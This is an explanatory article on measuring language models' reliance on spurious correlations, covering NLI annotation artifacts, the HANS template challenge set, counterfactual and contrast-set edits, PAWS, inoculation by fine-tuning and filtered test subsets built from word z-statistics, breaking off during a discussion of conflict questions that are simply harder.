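# Measuring robustness to spurious correlations with hand-built challenge sets and with filtered subsets of the original test set

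## Spurious correlations and why an average test score hides them

A spurious correlation is a link in the data between the correct answer and an input feature that is not what makes the answer correct. A model trained on such data can learn the feature instead of the task, and it will still get most answers right as long as the feature and the answer appear together. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and combined that with the hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions.

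Papers call such a feature a shortcut, an artifact, a bias or a spurious feature. A plainer word is *cue*, meaning a feature of the input that correlates with a certain answer in the data but does not make that answer right. *Reliance* is the degree to which a model's answers depend on a cue, so it is a property of the model rather than of the data. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) makes much the same distinction and uses "shortcut" only when a model bases its decisions on the correlation. A dataset can contain many cues that a particular model ignores, so counting the cues does not measure reliance.

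In photographs, water birds mostly appear in front of water, so the background is a cue to the kind of bird. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds around this correlation. They cut birds out of existing photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, so that in the training data 95% of water birds had water behind them and 95% of land birds had land. A model that relies on the background will mistake a water bird, such as a mallard, for a land bird when the bird is in a bamboo forest.

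The word "nobody" is an example from text. In natural language inference (NLI), a model reads two sentences, a *premise* and a *hypothesis*, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or leaves it open (the "neutral" label). *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) gives the premise "A boy in a large pool" and the hypothesis "Nobody is in a pool", which contradict each other. The word "nobody" does not by itself make the pair a contradiction, since the same hypothesis would follow from the premise "The pool is closed and empty". Yet *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) reports 52 occurrences of "Nobody" in the hypotheses of a standard NLI dataset, all labeled "contradiction".

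The bird cue reflects a real-world pattern, since water birds live near water, while the "nobody" cue comes from how people made the dataset.

### Where the cues in NLI data come from

Much of the research on cues uses NLI, partly because the task looks like a clean test of understanding and partly because it has two very large datasets. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the first, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which has 570,152 sentence pairs. The premises are photo captions. About 2,500 crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, wrote the hypotheses. Each worker saw a caption without its photo and wrote one new caption that was definitely true of the photo (entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one that was definitely false (contradiction).

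Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, used the same procedure on a wider range of text. Their dataset, MultiNLI, has 433,000 pairs, with premises from ten genres that include fiction, travel guides, government documents and telephone conversations. Only five of the genres appear in the training data. The test data have a "matched" part, from those five genres, and a "mismatched" part, from the other five.

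Workers who have to write many definitely false sentences soon find quick ways to do it. One is to negate the premise. Another is to say that the person in it is sleeping, which contradicts most captions because they describe somebody doing something. Three of the ten words that Poliak and colleagues list as most typical of contradictions in SNLI are forms of "sleep". Both habits appear even in the few random examples that the datasets' creators printed. In the SNLI examples, the false caption for a man inspecting a uniform is "The man is sleeping". Two of the six MultiNLI pairs are contradictions, and in both the worker negated the premise.

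Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, worked out the habits for all three labels:

- For entailment, workers swapped a specific word for a general one ("animal" for "dog") or deleted words. In 8.8% of entailed SNLI hypotheses every word already appears in the premise, against 0.2% of the others.
- For neutral, they added a plausible detail, often a purpose or a cause. Neutral hypotheses are longer as a result.
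- For contradiction, they used "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing", or an activity that rules out the one in the premise. The word "cat" is a cue too, probably because so many of the photos show dogs.

SNLI's instructions to annotators probably helped create these patterns. The sample caption was "Two dogs are running through a field", and the model answers used a general word ("There are animals outdoors"), a purpose clause ("Some puppies are running to catch a stick") and an incompatible activity ("The pets are sitting on a couch").

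Even the most telling words are fairly rare, so no single word predicts the label of many examples. Together, though, the words in the hypotheses were enough for a simple classifier that saw nothing else to label 67% of SNLI's test pairs correctly, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label. These patterns don't make the individual examples wrong. "Nobody is in a pool" does contradict the caption about the boy, and Gururangan and colleagues attribute the problem to the mix of examples rather than to any one of them.

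### Why a test from the same source cannot expose reliance

The usual way to test a model is to set aside a random part of the collected data, train on the rest and measure accuracy on the part set aside. This catches a model that has merely memorised its training examples. Bowman and colleagues made sure that no caption in SNLI's test set also appears in its training set. But the same workers wrote both sets, under the same instructions and with the same habits. If "nobody" tends to appear with contradiction in the training data, it does so just as often in the test data, so relying on the word raises a model's test score.

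In a toy experiment, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the shapes around, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned to classify by position instead of shape. Both rules fit the training pictures and the first test equally well, so more pictures from the same source could not have distinguished them.

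The same training method can also produce models that behave differently. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained models that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training. In applications from medical imaging to language, the models had equivalent scores on ordinary test data but behaved differently on tests built to probe them.

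Testing on new subject matter does not necessarily expose spurious correlations either. MultiNLI's mismatched test set covers genres that are absent from the training data, but the hypothesis-only classifier of Gururangan and colleagues scored 52.3% on it, barely less than the 53.9% it scored on the matched set. Most of the cues survived because the writing task was the same.

*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) points out that the web text used to train large language models may already contain the test items. A high score on MultiNLI can then come from understanding, from cues or from earlier exposure to the items.

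### A worked example

Suppose a test has 1,000 two-choice questions, and a cue points to the right answer on 900 of them. Those 900 questions are the *aligned subset*. The other 100, where the cue points to the wrong answer, are the *conflict subset*. Model A always follows the cue. Model B ignores the cue and is right 90% of the time on both subsets.

Model A correctly answers all 900 aligned questions and none of the 100 conflict questions. Model B correctly answers 810 of the aligned questions and 90 of the conflict questions. Both score 90% overall, so the average score alone gives no reason to prefer one to the other. On the conflict subset, A scores 0% and B scores 90%.

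Two more models make such scores easier to interpret. Model C cannot do the task and guesses every answer. Model D follows the cue on four of every nine questions and answers the rest as B does. The last column gives the *gap*, accuracy on the aligned subset minus accuracy on the conflict subset.

| Model | All 1,000 | 900 aligned | 100 conflict | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: follows the cue | 90% | 100% | 0% | 100 |
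| B: ignores the cue | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| C: guesses | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| D: follows the cue on 4 in 9 | 90% | 94% | 50% | 44 |

The pattern is general. Let a model follow the cue on a fraction *r* of the questions and solve the rest with accuracy *s*. It then scores (1 − *r*)*s* on the conflict subset and *r* + (1 − *r*)*s* on the aligned subset, so the gap is exactly *r*, the model's reliance. Its score on the whole test is 0.9*r* + (1 − *r*)*s*. With *s* at 0.9 this comes to 90% for every value of *r*, from no reliance to complete reliance. (Real questions are messier: the conflict questions may also be harder for other reasons, and then the gap overstates reliance.)

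In practice the conflict examples are often much rarer than one in ten. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds show a water bird on land. Sagawa and colleagues grouped the examples by label and cue and compared average accuracy with accuracy on the worst group. A standard image model of the time scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group. Sagawa and colleagues weighted each group by its share of the training data, so if the worst group was the water birds on land, its 40% error rate lowered the average by less than half a point. On MultiNLI, with negation words as the cue, the language model BERT scored 82.5% on average and 65.7% on its worst group.

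### Below chance and at chance

Models C and D both score 50% on the conflict subset. C cannot do the task, while D usually can, but the cue often overrides the correct answer. A conflict score at chance is therefore weak evidence on its own that a model relies on the cue. The aligned scores distinguish the two models, since C is at chance there too and D scores 94%.

A score well below chance is more informative. Guessing between two answers gives a score of about 50%, so a model that scores 10% must be picking the wrong answer systematically. On a conflict subset, the obvious explanation is that the model is following the cue.

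In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) tested four NLI models on sentence pairs where every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, which is a cue to entailment. The models were nearly always correct when the answer was entailment, but mostly scored under 10% when it was not, with chance at 50%. A model that always answered "entailment" would produce similar figures, but these models did well on MultiNLI, where that strategy would fail. Crowd workers scored 75% when the answer was entailment and 77% when it was not, so the non-entailment pairs were not simply more confusing.

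Those models are now outdated, but the same interpretation is still used. *Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) paired SNLI hypotheses with uninformative premises, so a model could find the original label only from the hypothesis's wording. On hypotheses whose wording had misled an earlier classifier, the language model RoBERTa scored below random, and the paper concludes that it has a substantial bias. Two systems that compare the hypothesis with a generated image scored close to random, which the paper interprets as some reliance on wording but no strong bias. However, a model that ignored these wording cues entirely would also be expected to score close to random, because it would have no other way to find the label.

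### Two ways to find questions on which the cue fails

Measuring a model's reliance on a cue requires questions where the cue points to the wrong answer. Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022), in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, took such questions from hand-built challenge sets and from filtered subsets of the original test set, and used both on the same models. They studied whether training a model to explain its answers makes it less reliant on cues, and the two kinds of test did not always give the same result.

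One way to measure reliance on a cue is to build a *challenge set*, a test set that people write, edit or generate from templates so that the cue fails. Ross and colleagues call theirs "manually annotated", a term that covers several methods. People may write every example from scratch, or change a few words in existing examples so that the right answer changes, as in one of the two sets that Ross and colleagues used. Experts may also write sentence templates and let a program fill in the nouns and verbs, which is how McCoy and colleagues made HANS, the other set. In each case, a person decides in advance which cue should fail. The new sentences may also differ from the training data in vocabulary, style or length, and these differences can lower a model's score even if it doesn't rely on the cue. Such a difference between training data and test data is called *distribution shift*.

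The other way is to select examples from an existing test set instead of writing new ones. A rule or a model chooses the examples, which form a *filtered subset*. A simple word-list rule, for instance, can keep the pairs that have "nobody" in the hypothesis and a label other than contradiction. Ross and colleagues chose this method to avoid adding another distribution shift, since the examples come from the same writers and the same source as the rest of the test. It also works where nobody has built a challenge set, and they knew of none for commonsense question answering, their second task. But it can only find examples that the original writers happened to produce. In the counts of Poliak and colleagues, "Nobody" never appears with any label but contradiction. The word-list rule would return nothing from those hypotheses, so somebody would have to write the sentence about the empty pool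 to test that cue.

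## Challenge sets built by hand

The sentence about the empty pool would be weak evidence on its own, because a model can get a single example wrong for any reason. Most challenge sets therefore contain hundreds or thousands of examples, which researchers produce with templates, edits or word swaps.

### Templates

McCoy and colleagues built HANS around three rules that a model might follow instead of working out what the sentences mean. They call these rules heuristics:

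- *Lexical overlap*: assume that a premise entails any hypothesis made only of its words.
- *Subsequence*: assume that a premise entails any unbroken run of its words.
- *Constituent*: assume that a premise entails any complete grammatical unit inside it, such as a clause.

The training data support all three heuristics. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training pairs in MultiNLI that fit the overlap heuristic and only 261 that contradict it. Even those 261 are weak evidence against it, because in 133 of them the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis does not ("I don't care" and "I care"). A model could handle these 133 with a separate rule about negation and keep the overlap heuristic for everything else.

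For each heuristic, the researchers wrote five templates on which it gives the right answer and five on which it gives the wrong one. One subsequence template has the premise "The [noun 1] [preposition] the [noun 2] [verb]" and the hypothesis "The [noun 2] [verb]". A program fills the slots to produce pairs such as "The lawyer by the actor ran" and "The actor ran", where the premise does not entail the hypothesis. With 1,000 examples from each template, HANS has 30,000 pairs, half of them entailments. It has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because contradiction and neutral were often hard to tell apart in these sentences.

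Two restrictions on the vocabulary rule out some other explanations for a model's answers. Any noun in the core vocabulary is a plausible subject for any verb, so HANS has no hypotheses like "The book read the student", which a model could reject as absurd without looking at the premise. Verbs also appear at least 50 times in MultiNLI's training set in each relevant construction when an example depends on their grammar.

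BERT scored 84% on MultiNLI's own test set. On HANS it did as follows:

| Heuristic | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow | BERT when the answer is entailment | BERT when it is non-entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The doctor was paid by the actor | The doctor paid the actor | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | The doctor near the actor danced | The actor danced | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | If the artist slept, the actor ran | The artist slept | 98% | 16% |

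The six scores average about 55%, close to guessing. Even the score for a single heuristic combines very different results. Within the overlap examples, BERT scored 39% when the premise joined two nouns with "and", but 0% when the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object ("The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge").

Those results date from 2019, but *Information Gain-Guided Causal Intervention for Autonomous Debiasing Large Language Models* (2025) found that large language models still lean towards entailment on HANS after ordinary fine-tuning (further training on a particular task).

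### Small edits that change the answer

Editing real examples avoids some of the strangeness of sentences like "The lawyer by the actor ran", which is grammatical but which hardly anybody would write. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to edit 2,500 film reviews from IMDb and 2,500 pairs from SNLI. Each edit had to make a different label correct, keep the text coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. For the reviews, workers turned positive reviews into negative ones and the reverse. For SNLI, they rewrote the hypothesis in one task and the premise in another, once for each of the two labels that the pair did not already have.

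For example, the premise "An elderly woman in a crowd pushing a wheelchair" entails the hypothesis "There is an elderly woman in a crowd". When a worker changed "woman" to "person" in the premise, the pair became neutral. Three other workers checked the label of each edited pair, and the researchers discarded about 9% of the data. The test portion has 488 edited reviews, 800 pairs with a new premise and 800 with a new hypothesis.

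After training on all of SNLI, BERT scored 90.4% on the original pairs, 74.3% on those with a new hypothesis and 54.3% on those with a new premise. It lost much less on the reviews, falling from 93.2% to 88.3%. A simple classifier based only on which words occur fell from 87.8% to 60.9% on the same reviews.

A model that reads only the hypothesis must give the same answer whatever the premise, which is why new premises lower its accuracy so much. Each hypothesis in this set comes with two new premises, one for each of the other two labels. If the model was right about the original pair, it gets both new pairs wrong, and if it was wrong, it gets exactly one of them right, so its accuracy on the new pairs should be half its original error rate. The hypothesis-only classifier that Kaushik and colleagues trained scored 69.0% on the original pairs, which predicts 15.5% on the new ones, and it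 scored 15.4%. For a hypothesis-only model with BERT's original score, the same calculation gives about 5%. BERT scored 54.3%, so it does use the premise, although the hypothesis may still sway it too often.

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, had experts do the editing instead, usually the people who had made the original dataset. They edited up to about 1,000 examples in each of ten datasets. A *contrast set* is a group of slightly changed versions of one test example, usually with different correct answers. For example, in a task about pairs of photographs, an editor could change "twice the number of dogs" to "three times the number of dogs", or keep the sentence and replace one of the photographs.

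Grouping the examples allows a stricter measure, *consistency*: the percentage of sets in which the model gets the original and every edited version right. Five of the ten datasets give an idea of the range:

| Dataset and task | Original test | Edited examples | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb: is a film review positive? | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| BoolQ: yes/no questions | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
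| NLVR2: is a sentence true of two photographs? | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| DROP: questions that need counting or arithmetic | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| UD English: what does a prepositional phrase attach to? | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

Consistency is low partly because a model must get every example in a set right. A model with 80% accuracy and randomly scattered errors would do so in only 41% of four-example sets. Consistency is therefore most useful when compared with the value expected from random errors. IMDb has one edited version per review, and accuracies of 93.8% on the original reviews and 84.2% on the edited ones would give a consistency of 79% if errors were random. Gardner and colleagues found about the same value, so consistency adds little to the two accuracies for IMDb.

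In the grammar task, a parser (a program that works out grammatical structure) has to decide which word a phrase belongs to. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase beginning with "with" belongs to "talks". In the edited version, "They demanded talks with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". The parser's consistency was only 17.3%, while scattered errors would give about 30%. It tended to get one version right and the other wrong, as if it had a fixed preference for "demanded" or "talks" and paid little attention to the rest of the phrase.

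### Word swaps that people check

*PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) introduced a challenge set for paraphrase identification, the task of deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. It contains pairs such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York", which have the same words but different meanings. The usual dataset for the task, Quora Question Pairs, has about 400,000 pairs of questions from the website Quora. Only about 1,000 of these pairs have exactly the same words in both questions, and 80% of those are paraphrases, so shared words are a cue that a pair is a paraphrase.

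A program first labels each word in a sentence by its part of speech and picks out the names of people, places and organisations. It then rearranges words of the same kind, turning "Can a bad person become good?" into "Can a good person become bad?" A language model scores how natural the results sound, and only about 3% of candidates pass. Next, people correct or reject each new sentence without seeing the original. Finally, five raters judge whether the two sentences are paraphrases, and a pair stays in the main dataset only if at least four of them agree. Too few raters agreed on a pair of questions about why 20th-century and 21st-century music are so different from each other, in which the two centuries were swapped.

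Swapping words usually changes a sentence's meaning, so it produces mostly non-paraphrases. Zhang and colleagues added paraphrases by translating Wikipedia sentences into German and back, which often changes the word order but keeps the meaning. PAWS has 108,463 pairs in all.

BERT scored 90.5% on the ordinary Quora test and 33.5% on the Quora part of PAWS. About 31% of the pairs in that part are paraphrases, so labeling every pair a paraphrase would score about 31%. BERT's score is close to that, which is consistent with it labeling pairs as paraphrases because they share words.

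### What authors control and what it costs them

Hand-built challenge sets have advantages that a random sample of test examples lacks. One is that failures are easier to explain. When BERT fails on "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge", there are few possible causes, because the words are common, the sentences are short, and only the order differs. Authors can also have people confirm the right answers, and they can compare a model's answers to two versions of the same item while keeping topic and style nearly constant.

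The work is slow, though. Kaushik and colleagues paid 65 cents per edit, and workers took four or five minutes over each. The whole study cost $10,778.14. Gardner and colleagues needed one to three minutes per example for most datasets, which comes to 17 to 50 hours for 1,000 examples, and about 15 minutes per example for the grammar task. Templates take far less work, because a program can fill them without limit. But the 30,000 pairs in HANS cover only thirty types of sentence, and adding another thousand subject-object swaps would reveal little about how a model handles other types.

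Authors also have to guess which cues models use. Gardner and colleagues advise dataset makers to list the abilities they want to test before they start editing. They kept models out of the editing process, because editors who see what a model gets wrong will come to focus on that model's particular mistakes. Experts may therefore spend hours on a cue that models don't use and miss one that models rely on.

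Editing by hand can also leave detectable traces in the text. Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT to tell edited texts from originals, and it succeeded on 77.3% of the reviews, where guessing would give 50%. The edited reviews therefore come from a somewhat different distribution, which could account for some of a model's drop in accuracy on them. On the SNLI pairs, BERT detected edits about as well as if it had always named the larger class. BERT's accuracy on the task itself fell by 5 points on the reviews, where it could detect the edits, and by 36 points on the SNLI pairs with new premises, where it could not. A detectable difference in style is therefore a poor explanation for the larger drop.

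### Other explanations for a low score

Low scores on a challenge set can also mean that the examples are harder or that their labels are wrong. Testing people on the same examples can check for both. Three linguists who did not know HANS scored 97% on a sample of it, so the labels are sound. McCoy and colleagues' crowd workers averaged 76%, while crowd workers in another study had reached 92% on MultiNLI. HANS is therefore harder for non-experts, but its non-entailment examples are no harder for them than its entailment examples.

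Gardner and colleagues tested themselves on four of their datasets, with each person answering questions someone else had edited. They scored 94.3% on the original film reviews and 93.9% on the edited ones. On Quoref, a set of questions about who or what a passage refers to, their score dropped 6.8 points after editing, while the model's dropped 15.1. Some of the model's drop on Quoref may be because the edited questions are harder.

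A model may also score poorly on a challenge set because of distribution shift. HANS partly controls for this, because the heuristics work on half of its examples. Those examples have the same vocabulary and stilted style as the rest, and BERT got nearly all of them right. If the style alone had confused BERT, its accuracy should have dropped on both halves. But a model that answers "entailment" whenever a sentence looks unfamiliar would produce the same scores.

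*Looking at the Overlooked* (Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar, 2022) trained BERT on MultiNLI and tested it on SNLI pairs in which every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. Crowd workers had written these hypotheses in the normal way, without templates. BERT scored 99.7% when the answer was entailment and 13.3% when it was not. The second figure is probably a little too low, because some SNLI labels are wrong, especially in rare groups like these non-entailment pairs. BERT still shows the same pattern here as on HANS, so the strangeness of HANS's sentences cannot explain it.

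The remaining possibility is that BERT cannot do what the examples require. If a model has never learned how passives work, it may rely on shared words instead. Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019), in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*, argue that a test is fair only if the training data are sufficient for the generalization it requires. A model that fails an unfair test may still be relying on a cue, but its failure doesn't show that a better learner would have passed with the same training data.

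### Fine-tuning on a few challenge examples

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed a way to find out whether the training data or the model is at fault. They take a model that has already learned the original task, continue its training on a small number of challenge examples, and test it again on both the original test set and the rest of the challenge set. They distinguish three outcomes:

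- The challenge score rises to the level of the original score, which stays high. The model could learn to handle these examples, and the original training data had too few of them.
- Neither score changes. The model has a weakness that a few examples cannot repair.
- The original score falls. The challenge set conflicts with the original data in some way, perhaps because it has different proportions of labels or cues of its own.

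"Inoculation by Fine-Tuning" tested the effect of fine-tuning models on a small number of challenge examples, using five NLI "stress tests" that Naik and colleagues had made by altering existing examples with simple rules. One test adds "and true is true" to the hypothesis, and another adds "and false is not true", which introduces a negation without changing the answer. On both, fine-tuning on 100 examples closed over 90% of the gap between the original and challenge scores for one of the two models, with no real loss on the original test. Fine-tuning barely helped with spelling errors, even for a version of the model that took individual letters as input.

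A third result exposed a flaw in the numerical reasoning challenge set. The set contains pairs such as "Tim has 350 pounds of cement" and "Tim has less than 750 pounds of cement", shortened slightly here. One model closed the whole gap after training on 100 examples, though its score on the original test fell substantially. A hundred examples are too few to learn arithmetic from, and Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules were enough to get more than 80% of the challenge set right. The rules work because the set contains a new, unintended cue. For example, 35% of its hypotheses contain "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those have the label "neutral".

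Much the same probably happened in question answering. Adversarial SQuAD, by Jia and Liang, adds a misleading sentence to a passage, such as one about a different quarterback in a made-up "Champ Bowl". After training on 400 of these examples, one model closed more than 60% of the gap but lost about 7 points on the original test. The misleading sentence always comes last, so the model probably learned to ignore the end of the passage. *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) notes that Liu and colleagues analysed their NLI results in more depth than their question-answering results.

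When Zhang and colleagues added about 12,000 PAWS pairs to the training data, BERT's score on the Quora part of PAWS rose from 33.5% to 85.0%, and its score on the ordinary Quora test stayed at 90.5%. A much simpler model with little information about word order improved only from 29.0% to 30.0% on the same part of PAWS. BERT had done poorly because its original training data lacked such examples, while the simpler model couldn't make use of them even after they were added.

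Fine-tuning adds evidence about the cause of the errors, but it doesn't overturn the original finding. A model that recovers after 100 examples relied on the cue before fine-tuning, and anyone who uses the original model will get the original errors.

*Diversify Your Datasets* (Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues, 2019) showed a weakness in that evidence, which is that a model may learn the challenge set without learning the skill it is meant to test. Rozen and colleagues generated hundreds of thousands of sentence pairs about numbers, and BERT seemed to have mastered them after about 10,000 training examples. By the logic of Liu and colleagues, this would mean that MultiNLI had merely lacked such examples. But when Rozen and colleagues trained BERT on numbers from 30 to 49 and tested it on numbers from 60 to 79 and from 200 to 299, its accuracy stayed below 70% even after 20,000 examples. They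 suggest that BERT had mostly memorised which pairs of numbers go with which answer. Their method is to test the model on examples that differ from the fine-tuning examples in one property at a time, such as the range of numbers, the verb or the complexity of the sentence.

McCoy and colleagues found the same problem with HANS. When they added 30,000 HANS-style examples to MultiNLI, BERT scored 100% in all six categories of HANS. They then repeated the training without certain types of sentence and tested BERT on the types they had left out. BERT did well on some, but scored 0% on passives where the answer was entailment. The training data still contained passives where the answer was non-entailment, so BERT had probably learned to treat the passive itself as a sign of non-entailment.

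Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, avoided training on HANS-style sentences altogether. They took sentences from MultiNLI and swapped subject and object, so that "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" became the premise for "16 El Grecos contain this small collection", with a non-entailment label. They added up to 1,215 such pairs to a training set of about 297,000. On the overlap examples in HANS where the answer is non-entailment, BERT's accuracy rose from 28% to 73%, and its MultiNLI score did not change. (The starting figure is higher than the 16% that McCoy and colleagues reported, probably because HANS scores vary between training runs.)

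Accuracy also improved on constructions that the new examples did not contain. On sentences like "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors", it rose from 41% to 89%. BERT seems to have already had the grammar needed for these sentences, but training on MultiNLI had not done enough to make it use that grammar. Accuracy on passives reached only 13%, so BERT may have lacked the knowledge they require. The low scores on HANS therefore seem to have had different causes for different sentences.

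### Overlap in one direction only

HANS also tests only half of the overlap cue, because in all its examples every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. A model that treats high overlap as a sign of entailment should also treat low overlap as a sign of non-entailment, and so wrongly reject hypotheses that follow from the premise but share few words with it. For instance, "People are outside" follows from "A couple sits in the grass", but the two sentences share no words.

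Rajaee and colleagues tested this by sorting all of SNLI by the share of hypothesis words that also occur in the premise. BERT, trained on MultiNLI, scored as follows in five of their seven groups:

| Hypothesis words found in the premise | Answer is entailment | Answer is non-entailment |
|---|---|---|
| All | 99.7% | 13.3% |
| 80% or more, but not all | 92.9% | 83.0% |
| 40% to under 60% | 74.2% | 91.9% |
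| Under 20%, but not none | 55.5% | 96.7% |
| None | 61.6% | 95.2% |

The bias towards entailment is severe at full overlap but mostly disappears once one or two words differ. The opposite bias, towards non-entailment, is milder but covers a much wider range of overlap. HANS has no examples with low overlap, so it cannot be used to detect this second bias.

This matters most when researchers use HANS to judge a remedy. Rajaee and colleagues tried three training methods that aim to reduce reliance on cues. One of them, product of experts, trains the main model alongside a weak model that learns the superficial patterns, which is meant to make the main model rely on them less. It raised BERT's score on the non-entailment half of HANS from 29.3% to 62.2%. But the score on the entailment half fell from 98.5% to 71.6%, so accuracy on HANS as a whole rose by only 3 points. On SNLI pairs with few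 shared words, none of the three methods did clearly better than ordinary training.

The objection doesn't change the original finding that BERT relied on full overlap, but it does mean that a good HANS score doesn't show that a model has stopped relying on overlap. Gardner and colleagues argue more generally that contrast sets and other challenge sets can reveal a fault but cannot establish that a model has none, because nobody can write every relevant example. For example, in *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles* (2025), three recent language models did much better on HANS than on new test sets that combine several cues in the same example, and their scores fell further as the number of cues rose.

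## Subsets of the test set where a named cue points to the wrong answer

Selecting conflict examples from an existing test set requires a rule for which features count as cues and which answer each one points to. Counting words in the training data is one way to get such a rule.

### Counting words

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) make the strict assumption that no single word in a language-understanding task should carry any information about the answer. A film review that contains "amazing" is usually positive, but a competent reader knows it may not be and reads the rest of the sentence. On this view, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious, even one that reflects how people really write reviews.

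The assumption provides a baseline. Suppose a word occurs *n* times in the training data, and a share *p̂* of those occurrences comes with a certain label. If the word carried no information, the share should be close to *p*₀, which is 1/3 when there are three equally common labels. The *z-statistic* expresses the difference in units of the variation that chance would produce:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

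If a word occurs 400 times, 60% of them with "contradiction", the difference from the expected one third is 0.267. Chance variation is about 0.024, so *z* is about 11.3. If a word occurs 90,000 times, 34% of them with "contradiction", the difference is only 0.007, but chance variation is only 0.0016, so *z* is still about 4.2. Chance would produce a value that high less than once in 50,000 tries, yet a model that answered "contradiction" whenever it saw this word would be right 34% of the time instead of 33.3%.

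So *z* measures how certain it is that a correlation exists, and is a poor measure of how much a model could gain from it. In the list that Ross and colleagues computed for SNLI, the word "for" has a *z* of 94 as a cue to the neutral label, while "nobody" has a *z* of 68 as a cue to contradiction. "Nobody" is by far the better predictor, but "for" has the higher *z* because it is much more common.

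Models do seem to pick up the weaker cues. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues gave an SNLI model single-word inputs. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest *z* to the 50 with the lowest. The model gave the label a higher probability on the high-*z* words, by 14.7 points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. One-word inputs are very unnatural, as they point out, and a word may have less influence inside a full sentence.

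A high *z* doesn't prove that a correlation is spurious, either, so someone still has to judge which correlations are. For example, in the task of deciding which word a phrase attaches to, a phrase that begins with "of" almost never attaches to the verb "have". That correlation comes from English grammar, so it is valid for a parser to learn.

### From cues to subsets

Ross and colleagues turned these counts into a test. They treated every word with a *z* above 2 as a cue, after dropping very rare and very common words. They also counted high overlap as a cue to entailment, meaning that at least 80% of the hypothesis's words appear in the premise. This gave them 3,496 cues for SNLI. They then sorted the test pairs:

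- A pair goes into the aligned subset, which they call TEST-EASY, if it has cues for the right label and none for the others.
- It goes into the conflict subset, TEST-HARD, if it has cues only for wrong labels.
- They leave it out if it has cues for the right label and for a wrong one.

An entailed pair with "sleeping" in it, for example, belongs in the conflict subset as long as nothing else in it points to entailment.

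Only 76 aligned and 333 conflict pairs remained, out of a test set of about 10,000. There are thousands of cues, including words as ordinary as "for", "to" and "there", so nearly every pair contains cues for several labels. The third rule also makes the conflict subset larger, although a cue should be right more often than it is wrong. The rule excludes a pair from the aligned subset if it contains a cue for either of the two wrong labels, but from the conflict subset only if it contains a cue for the right label. The remaining pairs are therefore unusual, and each answer changes the aligned score by 1.3 points.

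The threshold of 2 is also loose. About 2% of words with no connection to a label will exceed it by chance. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues corrected for the 28,000 words they were testing, which raises the threshold to about 5. The difference may not matter much for SNLI, because its strongest cues have values far above both thresholds. It matters more for CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday knowledge that Ross and colleagues also used. In that dataset, a cue is a word that appears in right answers more often than expected. Ross and colleagues found 43 cues, and the strongest, "fountain", has a *z* of only 3.5.

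The sizes of the CommonsenseQA subsets suggest that many of these 43 cue words were associated with right answers in the training data only by chance. The aligned subset has 82 questions, with a cue word in the right option, and the conflict subset has 372, with cue words only in wrong options. Words scattered at random over five options would land in the right one about 20% of the time, and the cue words do so in 18% of these questions (82 of 454). They therefore hardly predict the right answer in the test set. A model can still learn a chance pattern from its training data, and the models did score lower on the conflict subset, but the case that they rely on the cue words is weaker than for SNLI.

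### When the conflict questions are simply harder

The main weakness of filtered subsets is that they can differ in difficulty from the rest of the test set. Among the 1,000 two-choice questions from the first section, a cue points to the right answer on 900 and to the wrong one on 100. Suppose that Model E ignores the cue, and that the 100 conflict questions happen to be harder. It scores 92% on the aligned questions and 72% on the conflict questions. The difference in difficulty produces a 20-point gap even though the model does not rely on the cue.

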